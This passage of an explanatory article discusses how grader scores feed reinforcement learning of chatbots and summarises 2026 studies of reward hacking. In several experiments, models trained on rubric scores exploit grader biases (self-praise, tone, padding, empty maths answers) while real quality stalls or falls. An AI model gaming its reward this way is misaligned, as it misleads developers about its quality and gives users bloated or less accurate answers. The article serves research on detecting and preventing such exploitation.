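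Landesberg repeated the test with five other graders on 500 of the prompts.

| | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Under the bell-curve assumptions above, the share of the possible gain should equal the within-prompt correlation, and the last two columns match quite well. A developer who wants to choose between responses should therefore ask for the within-prompt correlation.

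Easy comparisons can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the model was no better at separating the four serious responses. The reference scores are proxies for quality, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two kinds of correlation.

### How a group of scores becomes a training signal

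Many developers now train on graders' scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, a grader scores them, and the software turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here are three groups of four replies.

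| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each 5 | Advantage of the lowest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.00 | 1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The model learns nothing from the first group, because identical scores give no training signal however high they are (*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, 2026). It learns the same thing from the second and third groups, although a 4 may be a quibble about wording and a 1 may mean that the reply insulted the sister. *ViRA* (2026) shows that when one response in a group of N scores lower than the rest, which all tie, its advantage is −√(N − 1), or −3.87 in a group of sixteen, whatever the size of the gap.

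*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that when scores are standardised within a group, adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. A grader who is a point too strict with every reply therefore does no harm, as long as her scores don't pile up at the bottom of the scale.

The drawback is that small errors get full weight. Suppose all four replies deserve a 5, but the grader gives a 4 by mistake one time in ten. About 34% of such groups will contain at least one mistake, and the model will train on differences in quality that don't exist. As the chatbot improves, more of its groups will consist entirely of replies that deserve a 5, so errors will make up more of the training signal.

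The grader's random mistakes largely cancel over thousands of prompts, so they slow training more than they misdirect it, but even a slight bias does not cancel. If the grader gives undeserved 4s mostly to short replies, the model will learn to avoid short replies, and standardisation makes each of those one-point deductions affect training as much as a real failure would.

One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts instead of each group's own. The 1 in the third group would then count four times as much as the 4 in the second, because it lies 3 points below its group's mean and the 4 lies only 0.75 below. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation isn't always better, though. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trained models to recommend items that people had named, scaling by group helped the 2-billion-parameter model, even though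 the paper shows that in the worst case it can give one person's vote the same weight as the agreement of all 40.

Another remedy is to break ties with pairwise comparisons. *ConRub-Med* (2026) did this when training on medical questions with groups of eight responses. If all eight had the same score, a grader compared them in four pairs, reading each pair in both orders. A response that won both times got an advantage of +1 and the other got −1. If the two verdicts disagreed, both responses got 0.

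A finer total also reduces ties, but *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that two responses with different strengths still get the same reward if their points add up to the same total. Opposite changes within a cluster cancel in the same way.

### Why training can raise bias faster than quality

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a grader's score as

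score = quality + bias + noise

where bias is the part of the score that comes from features the grader likes for no good reason. Training raises the total and can't tell which part a point came from. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when the bias part rises while quality stays flat or falls.

A simplified account of training shows when this should happen. If each step makes high-scoring responses a little more common, the average of any feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the score:

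change in quality ∝ Var(quality) + Cov(quality, bias)

change in bias ∝ Var(bias) + Cov(quality, bias)

Noise in the scores averages out because it doesn't covary with anything. The model can only learn from differences between its own responses, so the part of the score that varies more among them rises faster. A capable chatbot's replies to the woman may all be about equally wise but vary a lot in length, since length takes no skill. If quality and the bonus for length are unrelated and have variances of 0.04 and 0.16, the bonus rises four times as fast as quality.

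Quality is still rising in that example. It starts to fall when the things that add bias do more harm to quality, such as padding that buries the one sentence the woman needed. If the covariance between quality and bias is −0.06, quality changes by 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02 and bias by 0.16 − 0.06 = +0.10, in the same units, so the score rises by 0.08 even though the replies get worse.

In real training, nobody can observe the three parts separately. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a known bias. One model grader scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each bonus on two sets of tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The combined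 score then kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

The model was quickest to exploit bonuses for features that already tended to appear in its good responses. This fits the covariance account, because ordinary training makes such features more common before the bonus has much effect. The bonuses lowered the model's HealthBench scores. It scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. With the bonuses for tone and particular words, it scored 43.2 and 44.4, losing most of the gain from training. The bonuses were artificial and fairly large, so the experiment shows what a bias can do but doesn't measure how biased ordinary graders are.

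### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the failure before training. Their graders decided whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and sometimes accepted answers with no real content. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, the researchers calculated "exposure", which is how often the untrained model produced it multiplied by how often the grader accepted it.

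Of 36 main training runs with seven graders, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the model first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only six, so testing the grader for weaknesses isn't enough. A model is unlikely to soon exploit a flaw that it almost never produces.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because the advantage formula gives a passing response more credit when fewer responses in its group pass. If the grader accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each of them gets about 0.35. An undeserved pass therefore gets a far larger advantage on problems the model can't solve.

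The models produced empty answers so rarely that Lyu and colleagues had to induce these failures by adding examples to an earlier round of training. Three control runs without those examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The method also assumes yes/no verdicts. For a scale from 1 to 5, a rough equivalent would be to multiply how often a feature appears by how many undeserved points it earns, but nobody seems to have tested this.

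### Scale AI's study

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, reports the most informative recent test with ordinary graders. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of yes/no criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical responses the model produced before this training, the weak grader agreed with a reference panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

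The panel, which took no part in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues found the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected.

| Share of new credits that the panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
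|---|---|---|
| Weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong grader | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader in medicine, about two-thirds of new credits were undeserved by the end. The pattern was much the same when the researchers trained versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The percentage may have risen partly because real gains were running out, leaving mistakes as a larger share of new credits. The true rate may be higher, because a credit counted as undeserved only if all three panel members rejected it.

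The graders made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They passed a response that met only part of a criterion, credited something the response implied but didn't state, or accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The training also brought real improvement. GPT-4.1 graded both medical runs on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians and were not used in the training.

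| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The run with the strong grader improved until step 350 and then held nearly all of its gain. The run with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain after its peak (the paper says a quarter), but still ended well above where it began. The panel's own score for that run also rose, from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38. Training on a grader's scores can therefore produce real improvement as well as tricks. With the weak grader, the improvement lasted about 200 steps, but the grader's own score kept rising afterward, so it didn't show when the improvement had stopped.

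### When the criteria leave something out

A stronger grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out part of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained with the strong grader on 500 medical prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

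The comparison without the rubric used Likert ratings from 1 to 7, which help show what went wrong.

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. In the rubrics, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and only 9% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could become bloated or subtly false.

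I think the contrast between 85.8% and 78.4% somewhat overstates the damage. The models judging without the rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medicine, but they aren't a neutral standard. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's criteria mostly reward content, which helps explain how its scores could rise while the overall rating fell. Each configuration had only one training run, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

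The study's percentages don't carry over to Likert items, because they come from yes-or-no grading, which doesn't allow partial credit. A grader using a 1-to-5 scale can give a 3 to a response that meets half of a criterion. But it can still give a 5 to a response that deserves a 3, and training will favour whatever earned the extra points. To check for this, a developer could compare how much two graders' scores rise on the same scale. If the training grader's mean rises by 0.8 and a reference grader's by 0.3, the reference grader confirms only 38% of the gain. The comparison isn't affected if one grader is consistently harsher than the other, but it is affected if one uses a narrower range of the scale.

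Missing criteria are also a problem when the scores are used as targets. If a company trains its chatbot on scores for clarity, accuracy, warmth and usefulness, nothing in the target directly penalises a reply that is four times too long.

### Dropping criteria at random

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a model to score well with a second model that had learned to predict preferences. Quality rose and then fell as training went on, a pattern they called overoptimisation and that researchers now look for. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded responses during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded the model's responses to separate test prompts. For an 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then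 fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step. A set phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while a response that is better in many ways nearly always scores well. Within a step, the grader must apply the same criteria to all responses to a prompt so that their scores are comparable. The table gives Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600, as a percentage.

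| Model size | Medicine, none dropped | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none dropped | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the largest model's medical score by half a point. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping criteria independently, because a near-copy left in place could still reward the same phrase.

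Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Its peak without dropout was 67.5%, ten points above its late average with dropout. A developer who can afford a reference grader would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout. Dropout costs nothing extra and seems most useful for someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

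### Balancing the dimensions

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the rubric criteria for chat responses into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stalled, and the score for the criteria on conciseness fell steadily. The dimensions that improved had much more weight in the rubric than those that didn't.

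Suppose eight criteria cover a reply's content and two cover its style. If the scores are simply added, a reply can get the highest total in its group on content alone. Xia and colleagues address this by standardising scores within each dimension before combining them. They calculate one advantage for content and another for style, average the two with equal weight, and standardise the result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and compared its average score over steps 400 to 600 with the scores from other methods.

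| | Before training | Ordinary total | Better dropout rate | Balanced dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 81.76 | 83.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.54 | 55.68 |

Balancing scored between 1.92 and 8.99 points higher than the ordinary total. It clearly beat dropout except in medicine, where the rubrics were already fairly balanced. The largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, is also the most convincing, because the test's multiple-choice questions have correct answers and the scores don't depend on a grader's taste. But the test is small, and all the results come from one small model. Training on the ordinary total also beat the untrained model on all four benchmarks, by as much as 19 points.

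Both remedies would work with Likert items. A company that trains on ten items could leave out four at each step, or standardise the warmth and accuracy scores separately. Neither remedy helps with a single overall rating, because there are no separate items to drop or balance.

Balancing can also magnify noise. If four replies score 5, 5, 5 and 4 for safety and 5, 4, 2 and 1 for warmth, balancing makes the two dimensions count equally, even if the 4 was a grading mistake. Using equal weights is also a judgment about how much each dimension matters.

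Balancing the rubric's dimensions cannot make up for a quality that the rubric omits. Xia and colleagues therefore also propose adding the score of a model that predicts overall preference, after removing the part of that score that the rubric's dimensions already explain. They report that in chat this works better than training on the rubric score alone, the preference score alone, or the sum of the two.

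### Ratings or comparisons as training data

A developer can also collect human judgements first and train on them later. The usual method is to fit a reward model, which learns to predict the judgements and then scores new responses during training. With Likert data, the reward model learns to predict the rating. With pairwise data, it usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r_A − r_B)])

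where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two responses.

Comparisons have a longer record than ratings. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on human comparisons in 2017, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. These older results show that comparisons work, but they don't show that ratings work worse.

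A comparison between two replies records only which one the grader preferred, so a pair she would rate 5 and 1 looks the same as a pair she would rate 5 and 4. Ratings keep the level of each reply and, roughly, the distance between them. But they also depend on how severe each grader is, which cancels out in a comparison because the same person reads both replies.

Ratings also produce ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by rating each response separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The ratings tied on 59.8% of the pairs and captured 21.1% of the gain available from choosing the better response. Direct comparison tied on 3.9% and captured 61.2%. When the ratings tied but the reference favored one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart responses that it had rated the same.

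That advantage isn't guaranteed, since comparing every pair did worse than rating each response once when there were four responses and a fixed token budget. Landesberg also tested only selection, and none of the studies described here trains the same model on matched sets of ratings and comparisons. The case for using comparisons as training data is therefore plausible but indirect.

Pairwise comparisons don't remove a bias that voters share. If voters favour long or heavily formatted replies, a reward model can learn that preference from comparisons as easily as from ratings.

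Comparisons seem the better default when training needs only the order of responses to the same prompt and graders often give tied ratings or vary in how harshly they grade. Ratings are more useful when a developer needs to know whether any response was good enough to learn from, or which quality was lacking. Collecting both for a sample would show how often they disagree.

### Keeping a reference grader out of training

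Every study that found a model exploiting its grader relied on a second measure that was not a training target. To apply this, a developer sets aside some prompts, has a separate reference grader score the model's responses to them at regular intervals, and checks whether its scores diverge from the training grader's. A change in the gap matters more than its size, because a reference grader that always scores 20 points lower may simply be stricter. Constant strictness can't explain its scores falling while the training grader's rise. The developer should use the same version of the reference grader throughout, because an update can change how strictly it scores.

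Using the reference grader to pick the best checkpoint also makes its score a target, though only a mild one. Checking every 20 steps over 600 steps gives 30 scores, and the highest will be partly due to luck. Scoring the version the company releases on a fresh set of prompts gives a fairer figure.

The harder problem is finding a reference grader whose errors are independent of the training grader's. Rao and Callison-Burch found that model graders of quite different designs agreed more with one another than with the human labels on ordinal criteria, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Passing uncertain cases to a second grader gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, because the second was mostly wrong on the same cases. Even the more expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors. If the training grader and the reference grader both give higher scores to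 padded answers, their scores will rise together and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

Using a model from another company may therefore not be enough. Changing the question was the most revealing change in Scale AI's study, where the same three models reached opposite verdicts depending on whether they had the rubric. At least one check should therefore ask about overall quality without it. People who haven't seen the rubric could also read 50 pairs of replies, each with one from before training and one from after, without knowing which is which. If they think the older reply to the woman with the sister is better, a rise from 3.8 to 4.6 on the training grader's scale is no reason to release the new model.
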